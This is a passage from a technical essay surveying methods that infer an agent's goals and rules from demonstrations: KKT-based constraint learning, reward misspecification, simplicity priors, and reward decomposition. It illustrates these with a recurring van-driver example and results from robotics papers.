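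Zhang and colleagues build a learning method, counterfactual KKT, on this lemma. It uses only the expert's recordings to learn a model of how the robot moves. For each sampled stretch of 24 steps, it makes 64 randomly altered versions of the expert's actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those that score higher than the expert's. It then trains a network, which represents the rule, to mark those versions as forbidden, without anyone having to perform an unsafe action. A second part of the training applies a simplified version of the KKT conditions to the expert's own steps.

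The tests covered five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, each with a hidden rule. With the true reward, at least 92% of the selected alternatives in every task broke the rule. It was less certain which steps broke it, because the lemma guarantees only one bad step, while the training raises the network's average over all 24. Depending on the task, between none and a quarter of the steps in the selected alternatives were allowed. The HalfCheetah robot, for example, may not go back beyond a certain position. None of its selected alternatives broke that rule at the first step, although 83% were breaking it by the last.

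Both parts of the training are necessary. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on the alternatives, it classified every step in a separate dataset as forbidden, although 26% to 77% of them were allowed. When they trained it only on the expert's steps, it allowed too much in four of the five tasks.

### What a wrong reward does to the inference

The proof depends on the claim that no allowed trajectory has a higher reward than the expert's. This is true for the reward the expert is maximising, but may not be if an analyst has assumed a different one.

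The driver who likes 30 and is under no limits drives at 30. An analyst who assumes g = 50 thinks every speed between 30 and 70 would have been better, and so concludes that all of them are forbidden. An analyst who assumes g = 20 thinks the same of every speed between 10 and 30, and concludes that driving slowly is forbidden.

A wrong reward can still lead to correct prohibitions. If the driver wants to go 50 but keeps to a limit of 30, an analyst who assumes the driver wants 60 will correctly conclude that speeds between 30 and 90 are forbidden. A wrong reward causes false prohibitions only when it makes an allowed alternative look better than what the expert did.

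A wrong reward can also hide a real rule. If the analyst has mistaken the speed limit of 30 for a preference for driving at 30, no other speed earns more under the inferred reward, so a constraint learner that takes this reward as given will infer no limit.

An analyst who can bound the error in the reward can partly guard against it by requiring a larger lead. If the assumed reward is wrong by at most η at each step, the discounted errors along one trajectory add up to at most η/(1 − γ). The analyst may underrate the expert's trajectory by that much and overrate the alternative by the same amount, so the alternative is certain to be forbidden only if it leads by more than 2η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the value that Zhang and colleagues use, an error of 0.1 per step means the lead must exceed 20 points. Their method accepts any lead above zero, which is reasonable only when the reward is almost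 exactly right. But a learner that required a lead of 20 points would miss every rule that lowers the expert's total discounted reward by less than that.

Allowing for noisy choices makes the inference less certain, but it still depends on the reward. Shah and colleagues simulated two groups of experts crossing a grid of 36 tiles. One group preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and both were forbidden to enter water. The method received 20 unlabelled paths and had to learn both preferences and the shared rule. It correctly marked water tiles as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither group had visited because their goals took them elsewhere.

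Such methods use the learned reward to calculate the probability p that a path crosses a given tile. Suppose none of N recorded paths crosses it. Forbidding the tile then raises the log-likelihood of the recordings by −N ln(1 − p). With 20 paths and p = 1%, the gain is 0.2, too small to pass a sensible threshold. If the learned reward makes the tile too attractive, so that p = 20%, the gain is 4.5, and the false prohibition looks well supported.

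In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues test their method without the exact reward. They replace the reward first with a neural network trained to predict its values, then with one trained to match its slopes as well. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the resulting robot broke the hidden rule.

| Robot and what the rule limits | True reward | Network trained on values and slopes | Network trained on values only |
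|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Ant, speed of the joints | 15.3 | 67.0 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, angle of the foot | 17.6 | 37.3 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 51.1 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 100.2 | 138.0 |

Violations were roughly two to six times as frequent when learning from the values alone as with the true reward. Also matching the slopes made violations less frequent in all five tasks, but in three they were still more frequent than with the true reward. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

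The KKT conditions compare slopes, so an error in the reward's slope can become an error in the multiplier. Suppose a network's prediction of the van driver's reward is off by 0.1 × sin(100x). The predicted reward is never wrong by more than 0.1, but its slope can be wrong by 10, and so can the multiplier. An analyst who checks only how well the model predicts rewards could miss an error that large.

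This test was easy in one respect, because the networks learned from the true reward's values, so their errors were small and unrelated to the rule. The error in a reward inferred from behaviour is much harder to handle, because it may include the effect of the rule that the analyst is looking for.

### Learning the goal where the rules are slack

The third KKT condition suggests a way to separate the goal from the rule. Where a rule is slack, its multiplier is zero and the behaviour reflects only the goal. If the van does 50 on the open road and 30 in town, an analyst can learn the goal from the open road and then look for what slows the driver in town.

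Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, do this for robots. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a weighted sum of squares. One set of objective weights, Q, penalises the robot's position and velocity, and another, R, penalises effort. The rules are rectangular obstacles with unknown edges. Their method has three stages:

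1. It cuts each demonstration into overlapping segments of three points and estimates the weights separately for each segment, as if there were no obstacles. A statistical test for outliers then picks out segments whose weights look unusual. The method assumes that an obstacle was affecting the robot there.
2. It discards those segments and estimates a single set of weights from all the others.
3. It keeps these weights fixed, goes back to the complete demonstrations, and searches for the obstacles that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions.

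The method needs some slack segments, so it would not work for a driver who is at the limit all day. It also assumes that the weights never change. If the van driver enjoys going slowly in town, the town segments will look unusual, and the method will attribute the change to a rule.

Chaubey and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated scenarios, each with one to three obstacles and two to six demonstrations. The robot was a point moving in a plane, with known limits on its velocity and acceleration. To see what wrong weights do, the researchers also skipped the first two stages and supplied the weights themselves. The weights in Q add up to 1. The researchers shifted a small amount σ from the weight on vertical position to the weight on horizontal position, or the other way when σ was negative.

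In the table, overlap is the area that the inferred and true obstacles share, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the scenarios. A run counts as converged if the solver finds a feasible solution within ten minutes.

| σ | Converged runs | Overlap with the true obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.494 |
| −0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.744 |
| −0.001 | 4 of 8 | 0.744 |
| 0 (true weights) | 8 of 8 | 0.994 |
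| +0.001 | 6 of 8 | 0.869 |
| +0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.494 |
| +0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.244 |
| +0.020 | 1 of 8 | 0.242 |
| Weights learned by the method | 8 of 8 | 0.994 |

Moving a thousandth of the total weight stopped the solver from converging in a quarter to a half of the scenarios. Moving a hundredth cut the overlap to about half in one direction and about a quarter in the other. The weights the method learned did as well as the true ones.

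The averages fit an all-or-nothing pattern, in which the solver either finds the obstacles in a scenario almost perfectly or misses them. Two successes and six misses would give an overlap of 0.244, and the other rows fit the same pattern. On this reading, the solver succeeded in 4, 6, 6, 8, 7, 4, 2 and 2 of the eight scenarios, from the top row down to the largest σ. Some of these successes must have come from runs that didn't count as converged.

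This reading also explains the high F1 scores that Chaubey and colleagues report. F1 combines precision (how much of the inferred area is correct) with recall (how much of the true area the method finds). It stays above 0.98 even at the largest σ, where precision is 0.391 and recall is 0.247. These scores match the other columns only if the average leaves out the scenarios where the method found nothing. They are therefore weak evidence of how robust the method is, though Chaubey and colleagues take them as a sign that it balances precision and recall well.

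The solver mostly missed real obstacles here, whereas the analyst with the wrong idea of the van driver's goal invented a limit, probably because the analyst's rule was more flexible. The analyst could set the limit at any speed, so it could compensate for a wrong g. The solver could use only a few rectangles, which can't explain why a robot in open space fails to follow the path that the wrong weights predict. The conditions therefore fail along much of the trajectory, and the solver finds no good answer. A neural network that can forbid any region could compensate for more of the error.

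The perfect score for learned weights is also a best case. The simulated demonstrations were exact solutions of the assumed problem, and the method recovered the weights to about twelve decimal places. People are less consistent. In another test, a person guided a real robot arm by hand to tip a ball from a cup into a bucket. The outlier test flagged many segments where no rule was binding and the person had merely moved a little inefficiently. In one demonstration, the estimated weights in those segments looked no different from the weights where the rule was binding.

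The method still found the correct constraint. Chaubey and colleagues credit this partly to having several demonstrations, which left enough good segments for learning the weights. Wrongly flagging a segment only discards data, because the third stage uses the complete demonstrations. Failing to flag a segment is worse, because the effect of the rule then distorts the estimate of the goal. If one in ten of the van's supposedly slack segments comes from town, the average gives g = 48 instead of 50. The analyst then underestimates the multiplier in town by 2 and can't explain why the driver does 50 on the open road.

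### When the analyst isn't sure of the goal

An analyst who is unsure of the reward could consider a range of possible rewards and accept only the prohibitions that hold for all of them. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) does this by describing every combination of reward and rule for which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions. It calls a state guaranteed unsafe only if every rule in those combinations forbids it, and guaranteed safe only if every rule allows it.

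Uncertainty about the objective can only reduce what an analyst can learn about the constraints. Each extra objective the analyst considers possible may add rules that fit the data, and never removes one. With more candidate rules, fewer states are forbidden by all of them or allowed by all of them, so the analyst can be sure about fewer states.

How much the analyst can still infer about the rule depends on which objectives are in the range. Suppose the van travels at 30, and the analyst knows that any rule is an upper speed limit and that the driver prefers a speed between 40 and 60. A driver with any preference in that range would go faster than 30 unless the limit were 30, so the analyst can be sure of the limit without knowing the exact preference. If the range starts at 30 instead, the driver may be going 30 by choice, and the analyst can't be sure that a limit exists.

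Chou and colleagues show the same thing with paths around a rectangular obstacle. They first used an objective that was a weighted sum of squared horizontal and vertical movements, with two unknown weights between −5 and 5. Because the weights could be negative, the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible, which would explain a detour without any obstacle. The method therefore could not guarantee that any state was safe or unsafe. They then used an objective with 20 unknown weights, all between 0.001 and 5, so every possible objective penalised movement. Knowing the sign of the weights helped more than having few of them, and the method recovered the obstacle exactly.

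The drone experiment shows that errors can also move between rules. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay within limits on its tilt, rotation and controls, which together involved 23 unknown numbers. Chou and colleagues gave the KKT method only a range for each objective weight, from 0.01 to 3, but gave the exact weights to the earlier method, which samples better trajectories. The earlier method's accuracy still fluctuated as they added demonstrations, partly because new data could lead it to attribute an unsafe trajectory to a different binding rule.

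A robot that acts only if every possible rule allows it may be unable to act at all. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), the same three researchers point out that a robot arm in a cluttered home might have no path left if it tried to satisfy every constraint that fits the demonstrations. Their method instead gives each of these constraints a probability, plans a path that is safe with a chosen probability, and updates the probabilities with whatever the robot senses on the way.

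### Correlated errors

When an analyst estimates the goal and the rule together from noisy data, the trade-off between them appears as a correlation between their errors. Rickenbach and colleagues write the balance of gradients as a linear regression in which the objective weights and the multipliers are both unknown coefficients. If changing a weight has almost the same effect on the equation as changing a multiplier, the regression can hardly separate their effects, a problem statisticians call near-collinearity.

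Suppose the van driver dislikes going fast in heavy traffic, and a soft rule limits speed near schools. Let t be the amount of traffic on a trip and s the number of schools on the route. The driver's preferred speed is g − θt, where θ measures the dislike of traffic, and driving at speed x past s schools has a cost of sx. The last KKT condition then gives

x = g − θt − λs,

to which we add a random error with standard deviation σ (no relation to Chaubey and colleagues' σ). The goal contains θ, and λ is the rule's multiplier. Measure t and s from their averages and scale each to have a variance of 1 over n trips, and let ρ be the correlation between them. For ordinary least squares, the estimates of θ and λ have

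Var(θ̂) = Var(λ̂) = σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)) and Corr(θ̂, λ̂) = −ρ.

With 100 trips and a random error of 5 miles an hour, each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 if traffic and schools are unrelated. If schools are nearly always on busy roads, so that ρ = 0.99, the standard error rises to 3.5 and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.99. If the true values are both 4, an analyst could easily get 7.5 for the dislike of traffic and 0.5 for the rule, and conclude that the driver hardly cares about the rule.

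The standard error of the sum of θ and λ is still only 0.5, but that of their difference is 7.1. When we plot how well each pair of values fits the data, the pairs that fit well form a long, narrow ridge along the line θ + λ = 8. Raising θ by 1 and lowering λ by 1 typically changes the predicted speeds by only 0.14 miles an hour, far less than the random error of 5.

If ρ were exactly 1, the ridge would be level and endless, and no amount of data could distinguish the two explanations. When ρ is 0.99, more trips help, but the analyst would need about 5,000 to estimate θ and λ as precisely as 100 trips would if traffic and schools were uncorrelated.

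The formula also assumes that the analyst measures traffic and schools without error. Rickenbach and colleagues take the known quantities in their regression from noisy recordings. They point out that this generally biases least squares, so the estimates can settle at the wrong point on the ridge no matter how many demonstrations the analyst collects.

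## Can a preference for simple explanations settle which is which?

When several explanations fit the same data, people usually choose the simplest. Constraint-learning methods do the same when they treat the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. The known reward already separates the goal from the rules, so simplicity is used only to choose among rules. If the reward is unknown, a preference for simplicity would also have to separate the goal from the rules.

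### Finding the most likely rule

Scobee and Sastry developed the best-known version of this approach. They start from a nominal model, which includes the environment and a reward but not the special rules. The analyst can use a generic reward or learn one from behaviour recorded before the rules applied.

Under exponential choice, N independent recorded paths have the probability

P(D | C) = Π e^R(ξ) / Z(C)ᴺ,

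where D is the set of recordings, C is a set of bans, R(ξ) is the reward of a path ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that C allows. If any recorded path breaks a ban, the probability is zero. Because the reward is fixed, the numerator is the same for every set of bans that the recordings respect, so the bans matter only through Z(C). A ban on paths with a total probability of p makes the recordings 1/(1 − p)ᴺ times as likely.

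Taken literally, this leads to the extreme solution of banning everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by adding one ban at a time:

1. For each state, action and feature (a labelled property such as "school street"), they calculate the share of paths that would include it at least once under the current model.
2. Among those that never occur in the recordings, they ban the one with the largest share.
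3. They recalculate the shares and repeat, stopping when the best remaining ban improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the model's distribution over paths is from the recorded one. Banning a share p of the model's paths reduces this divergence by −ln(1 − p). Their usual threshold is a reduction of 0.1, so the method bans only things that would otherwise appear in at least 9.5% of the model's paths.

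Suppose an analyst applies this method to a van driver who always drives at 30. The analyst knows that the driver's preferred speed is 50 and gives the method individual whole-number speeds as candidate bans. The nominal model predicts a speed of 50 on 40% of trips, so the method bans 50 first. The model then predicts 49 or 51, so the method bans those next and continues outwards until it has banned every speed from 31 to 70. After these forty bans, the model predicts 30 on almost every trip and the method stops. If the analyst had included "above 30" among the candidates, the method would have added it first and stopped after one ban. That ban also forbids 80, which the forty bans allow. The smallest set of rules therefore depends on which candidates the analyst supplies.

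Adding bans one at a time may also miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that the first i bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i bans could remove. This bound is 75% for two bans and never falls below 63%.

In a test on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations, the method correctly found a banned feature, a banned action and banned squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that someone crossing from the bottom left to the bottom right would rarely make even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the demonstrations closely even though many of the bans it inferred were false.

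In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from earlier walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but also banned three empty squares. It did not ban some of the obstacle's squares, because the other bans already made visits to them unlikely. Lowering the threshold would have banned those squares too, but at the risk of more false bans.

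Because the threshold applies to the improvement per recording, it can prevent a ban that the data strongly support. If 5% of trips would be expected to cross a certain square, banning it improves the fit by only 0.05 per recording. The method would then never ban the square, even after 1,000 trips had all avoided it and the likelihood favoured a ban by more than 10²² to one.

Penalising the size of the constraint set doesn't reliably lead to small sets either. Liu and colleagues' benchmark tested four constraint-learning algorithms on four small maps. Two of the algorithms included such a penalty, but in most cases the inferred set was larger than the true one. Three of the four algorithms still learned to behave much like the expert, so good behaviour didn't show that they had found the right rule.

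### Where errors in the known reward go

Behaviour reveals the combined reward q = r − λc, apart from harmless changes such as shaping, so an analyst who knows r can subtract q from it to find the rule's contribution, λc. If the analyst assumes r + e instead of r, the subtraction gives λc + e, and the inferred rule contains the whole error.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) uses this subtraction to learn penalties instead of bans. It describes the known reward and the combined reward as weighted sums of the same features, and the penalty on each feature is the difference between its two weights. If the known reward's weight on a feature is two points too high, the inferred penalty is also two points too high.

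With bans, the error acts through the probability p. If a wrong reward overrates a legal region, as it did with the tile, it raises the share of trips expected to cross that region, so a false ban looks well supported.

### A ban or a penalty?

Now suppose that the reward is correct and 20% of trips should cross a certain region. If 20 trips all avoid it, something is probably keeping drivers away. It could be a ban or a penalty of k points, and the penalty might reflect either a dislike that is part of the goal or a soft rule. A penalty lowers the odds of crossing the region from 1:4 to e⁻ᵏ:4. The table compares the possibilities.

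| Explanation | Trips that cross the region | Likelihood after 20 trips avoid it, relative to no aversion | Trips needed, all avoiding it, to make a ban 20 times as likely as this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aversion | 20% | 1 | 14 |
| Penalty of 1 | 8.4% | 15 | 35 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1.2% | 68 | 243 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.17% | 84 | 1,780 |
| Ban | 0% | 87 | – |

The 20 trips are strong evidence of some aversion, but they are only 1.28 times as likely under a ban as under a penalty of 3. A maximum-likelihood method still chooses the ban, because no penalty can fit better than a ban when nobody has entered the region. If the method considers only bans, the analyst won't see that a penalty fits nearly as well.

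A single trip through the region also rules out a ban, which is why Scobee and Sastry need recordings without any violations, but no number of trips that avoid the region can rule out a large enough penalty. The difference between a ban and a penalty matters if the goal changes. If crossing the region becomes worth five points more, a driver with a penalty of 3 will cross it on 65% of trips, while a driver under a ban still never will.

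Glazier and colleagues found little practical difference between the two explanations. They ran their penalty method on data from Scobee and Sastry's grid, where the true rules were bans. The penalty method matched the demonstrations about as well as the method that uses bans, and was at least as good at avoiding false constraints.

To make this comparison, they had to turn penalties into bans. They converted each penalty into a probability that the thing is forbidden, based on its size relative to the spread of the rewards, and counted any probability above a cut-off as a ban. A cut-off of 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4 times the spread, worked best. Above 0.7 there were fewer false bans, but the model fitted the demonstrations less well. The analyst therefore chooses where a penalty becomes a ban, rather than learning it from the data.

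Their tests on soft constraints provide less evidence about this distinction, because the penalties were almost bans. Every penalty was 50 points and each step lost 4, so breaking a rule was as bad as taking more than twelve extra steps. On a grid nine squares wide, agents would hardly ever choose to break one.

### Simplicity and irrational agents

Armstrong and Mindermann study simplicity in a related problem with two unknowns: what a person wants, and how the person turns those wants into actions. They call the second unknown the planner. It is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer has the best possible data, knowing the environment and what the person would do in every state.

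"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their Theorem 2, which they state informally, compares a "reasonable" pair, one that fits human judgements of the person's biases and rationality, with the alternatives. It says that some degenerate pairs are simpler than the reasonable one, and that another pair is about as simple but has exactly the opposite reward. They give three degenerate pairs:

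- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do and does it for that reason.

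Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three degenerate pairs are simple by comparing them with the behaviour they explain. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that explains the behaviour produces that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs, so their complexity is within a small constant of the simplest possible pair's.

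To get the opposite reward, they replace R with −R and make the planner reverse the sign of any reward it receives. The two changes cancel and add very little code. Both arguments assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly, because someone could always invent a language in which the reasonable pair is written as a single character.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first degenerate pair remains among the simplest when complexity includes running time. The other two do as well if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair.

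The claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is less secure, and they call it a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair has to specify how strongly each bias acts and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a reasonable pair.

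These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour. If people's actions come from goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might work the same way. The degenerate pairs, which must include a program for the behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair.

The problem of the opposite reward remains even if the conjecture is false. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference would favour one reward over its opposite by about 1,000 to one. But there may be no such difference, since a program that minimises −R needn't be longer than one that maximises R. Control engineers routinely write objectives as something to minimise.

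### From planners to rules

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss rules, so applying their argument to goals and rules extends their result. The two problems have the same structure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Armstrong and Mindermann's setting as one in which the reward and the model of behaviour are learned together from a single stream of data. When goals and rules are inferred together, the rule takes the place of the model of behaviour.

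If the environment is known and the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, the two extreme solutions correspond to two of the degenerate pairs. The first has no rules and a reward of log π, so the agent wants to do what it does. The second has a constant reward and rules that permit only π, so the agent wants nothing. A short program can compute either solution from the behaviour, so both are close to the simplest pair possible.

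The opposite goal can also explain the behaviour when paired with a suitable rule. Let r be the true reward, and let q = log π be the reward that explains the behaviour without rules. An agent with the reward −r behaves in the same way under a rule with the cost −r − q and a threshold equal to the behaviour's own cost. This cost comes from the earlier formula c = (r − q)/λ, with −r in place of r and λ = 1. A short program can compute this reward and rule from the true ones, so the pair can't be much more complex than the true pair.

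But the extension is weaker than the original in two respects. In the original, a planner can include a separate reaction to every circumstance, whereas in the extension the agent must pursue its goal competently within its rules. A reward of log π learned while an employer limits motorway use also gives the wrong prediction once the employer lifts the limit.

The conjecture is also less plausible for rules than for biases. A full account of human biases would be very long, but many rules are short because people have to remember and enforce them. "Get there quickly, but never exceed 30 in town" may well be the shortest description of a year's driving. So simplicity is probably more useful for telling goals from rules than for telling goals from biases, if the data are varied enough for the true pair to be the shorter description.

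### Assumptions about what people want

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a likely goal or as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data, and they don't regard their result as a reason for despair.

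*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where researchers were able to infer what professional tennis players believe about how their serving strategy affects their chance of winning. The inference was possible because it is reasonable to assume that a professional wants to win. That assumption comes from knowledge of tennis, not from a preference for short programs.

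A similar assumption for the van would be that drivers paid per parcel want to save time. A driver who stays at 30 on a clear road is then probably obeying a limit. But if this driver is paid by the hour and enjoys a quiet drive, the assumption doesn't apply, and the analyst will infer a limit that doesn't exist.

In the test with the 16 volunteers, Scobee and Sastry assumed only that an obstacle on the floor wouldn't change what people want when they cross a room. They didn't have to know in advance what that was. This weaker assumption is easier to defend, but it requires recordings from before the rule applied.

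Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, get the assumption from examples. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict the reward behind new behaviour, without an explicit model of how people plan. They prove that this gives the best possible inference under standard assumptions, with unlimited data, and when the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Their method came close to the highest achievable score on an existing benchmark of behaviour by imperfect planners.

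Their method infers rewards but not rules. Extending it to infer rules as well would require recordings labelled with both, perhaps from drivers whose pay and instructions the analyst knows. Differences between those drivers and the ones being studied could also cause errors. For example, a network trained on drivers paid by the parcel could infer the wrong rewards or rules for drivers paid by the hour.

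Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

### Three tie-breakers for one driver

An analyst without such knowledge still has to choose among the pairs that fit the data. Three obvious tie-breakers are the fewest rules, the smallest reward and the shortest joint description.

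Suppose an analyst records the van's speed on three days. On the open road, the driver does 60 on a day with many parcels, 50 on an ordinary day and 25 in fog. In town on the same days, the driver does 30, 30 and 25. For the joint description, the analyst counts the numbers needed to state the goal and the rule, one for each preferred speed or limit. A preferred speed can apply to a whole day or to one place on that day.

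| Tie-breaker | Goal it chooses | Rule it chooses | Numbers needed | Speed in town on the busy day if the rules were lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest rules | A separate preferred speed for each day and place | None | 6 | 30 |
| Smallest reward | No preference | A minimum and a maximum speed for each day and place | 12 | Any speed |
| Shortest joint description | Preferred speeds of 60, 50 and 25 for the three days | At most 30 in town | 4 | 60 |

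Each of the first two tie-breakers would choose the same kind of explanation for every driver. If the reward is free to vary, choosing the fewest rules means choosing none, because a preference can always take the place of a rule. If the rules are free to vary, choosing the smallest reward means choosing zero. Even when the analyst knows the rule, preferring a small reward can understate the goal. In the earlier motorway example, it would give the motorway a value of 1.10 instead of 2.

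The shortest description includes the limit here because the driver's goal varies while the limit stays the same. With n kinds of day, listing a preferred speed for each kind and one limit takes n + 1 numbers, while listing separate preferences for the two places takes 2n. For ten kinds of day, that is 11 numbers instead of 20, but for one kind of day both descriptions take 2. If the analyst sees only one speed of 30, "likes 30" is shorter than "wants 50 but may not exceed 30", whichever is true.

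Even with many kinds of day, which explanation is simpler depends on the language used to write them. If the language has an expression for "the smaller of", the analyst can write that in town the driver prefers the smaller of the day's usual speed and 30. This explanation also takes n + 1 numbers, but it contains no rule. It predicts the same speeds as the explanation with a speed limit while the limit applies, but it also predicts that the driver will still go no faster than 30 in town after the limit is lifted.

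## How do methods that learn both divide the behaviour between them?

Only a few methods learn a goal and a rule together. Each one restricts in advance what a goal or a rule can look like, which determines what behaviour it attributes to each. For example, Chaubey and colleagues' method assumes that the goal never changes and that the rule sometimes doesn't apply to the robot. Other methods divide the behaviour by the features it involves, by whether it aims at a destination, or by whether it concerns a type of place or a single spot.

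### Transferable constraint learning

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn the combined reward and then split it. Their method, transferable constraint learning, writes the overall reward r as

r = r_p + r_c,

where r_p is the task reward (the goal) and r_c is the remainder. The cost is c = −r_c. The method needs demonstrations and a class of possible task rewards, which the researchers define by choosing features that matter for the task, such as the distance to a destination. It doesn't need the task reward itself.

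One objective fits the overall reward to the demonstrations:

J_IRL(r, π) = E_demo[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)] − H(π).

Here π is a policy and H(π) is its entropy. One average is over the demonstrations and the other is over the policy's own behaviour. The policy minimises J_IRL by earning a lot of reward while staying random. The method then searches for the reward that maximises this minimum. This is a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning suited to random environments.

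The other objective makes the split:

J_RD(r_p, π) = E_s[KL(π_p(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))].

π_p is the policy of an agent that cares only about the task reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average is over the states that π visits. The method picks the task reward in the class for which this divergence is smallest. The goal therefore explains as much of the behaviour as its class allows, and the constraint gets the rest.

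Jang and colleagues train a function Q_p to estimate the long-run value of each action under the task reward, because finding π_p exactly for every candidate would take too long. They compare the policies proportional to e^Q_p and e^Q, where Q is the same estimate for the overall reward. They also add a penalty of (Q_p − (r_p + γV_p))² to keep Q_p consistent with some task reward in the class. V_p is the value of the next state, assuming the agent follows the overall policy from there.

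A constraint also needs a threshold. The method uses the largest cost of any single step in the demonstrations,

ξ = max c(s, a) over all demonstrated steps,

so every demonstration keeps the rule by definition. To reuse the rule, a user supplies a new task reward, and a constrained learner maximises it while adjusting a multiplier on c. One careless step by one demonstrator can therefore loosen the rule for every later task. The researchers also want the limit to hold at each step, but the problem they write down for the new task only limits the average cost, which is weaker.

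They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations of each:

- Carrying an object on a tray to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15°. The goal features were the positions of the tray and the goal.
- Following a curved wall to a goal while staying between 0.1 and 0.15 units from the wall. The only goal feature was the distance to the goal.
- Wiping a curved surface while pressing on it with a force of at least 0.8. The only goal feature was again the distance to the goal.

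The demonstrations of tray-carrying used a bar-shaped object. The tests covered 6,000 environments with three types of object, half with starting points and goals like those in the demonstrations and half with random ones. A run succeeded if the tray and the object reached the goal with the object still upright. Transferable constraint learning succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs. With two new objects, it led the next best method by up to 72%. That method, ICRL, is a constraint learner that takes the task reward as given. The success rates of ICRL and two other baselines fell sharply when the object changed, and Jang and colleagues suspect that the constraints from these methods still contained parts of the original task.

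On 100 new walls and 100 new surfaces, transferable constraint learning broke the rule less often than any of the five baselines. Two of the baselines often reached the goal, but mostly by breaking the rule. A real robot arm that learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar also carried a T-shaped object without tilting it much.

The researchers tested how accurately each method separates the goal from the rule, using 100 demonstrations of a point moving to a goal in a plane. They sampled 1,000 values of the inferred rule in each of 100 random environments and compared them with the true goal and the true rule. For transferable constraint learning, the correlation with the true goal was close to zero, and the correlation with the true rule was higher than for any baseline. They plot these correlations but don't give the numbers.

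These are good results, but the three robot tasks suited the method. The true reward in each depended only on the distance to the goal, and the researchers chose goal features that could express it. The rules concerned tilt, distance from a wall and contact force, which those features could not express. So the experiments show that the method can separate the goal from the rules when someone has already chosen the right goal features, but not what it does when those features are wrong.

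### When the list of goal features is wrong

Suppose a van driver chooses among four roads: fast and scenic, fast and dull, slow and scenic, and slow and dull. Speed is worth 2 points to the driver, scenery is worth 4, and there are no rules. With exponential choice, the driver takes a fast road on 88% of trips and a scenic one on 98%, and whether the chosen road is fast is independent of whether it is scenic.

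The analyst thinks the goal is only about time, so the class contains only rewards for fast roads. Any policy in this class splits its trips evenly between scenic and dull roads. The policy closest to the driver's behaviour also takes a fast road on 88% of trips, so the analyst correctly infers that a fast road is worth 2. The remaining 4 points for scenery become a penalty of 4 for every dull road and 0 for every scenic one, so the analyst mistakes the driver's taste for a rule.

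How much harm this does depends on the threshold. There is a 70% chance that the driver never takes a dull road in 20 recorded trips, in which case the threshold is 0 and the learned rule bans dull roads. If an urgent parcel later makes a dull road worth 10 points more, the driver would almost always take it, but a robot van that follows the learned rule never would. If the recordings include even one trip on a dull road, the threshold is 4 and the rule bans nothing.

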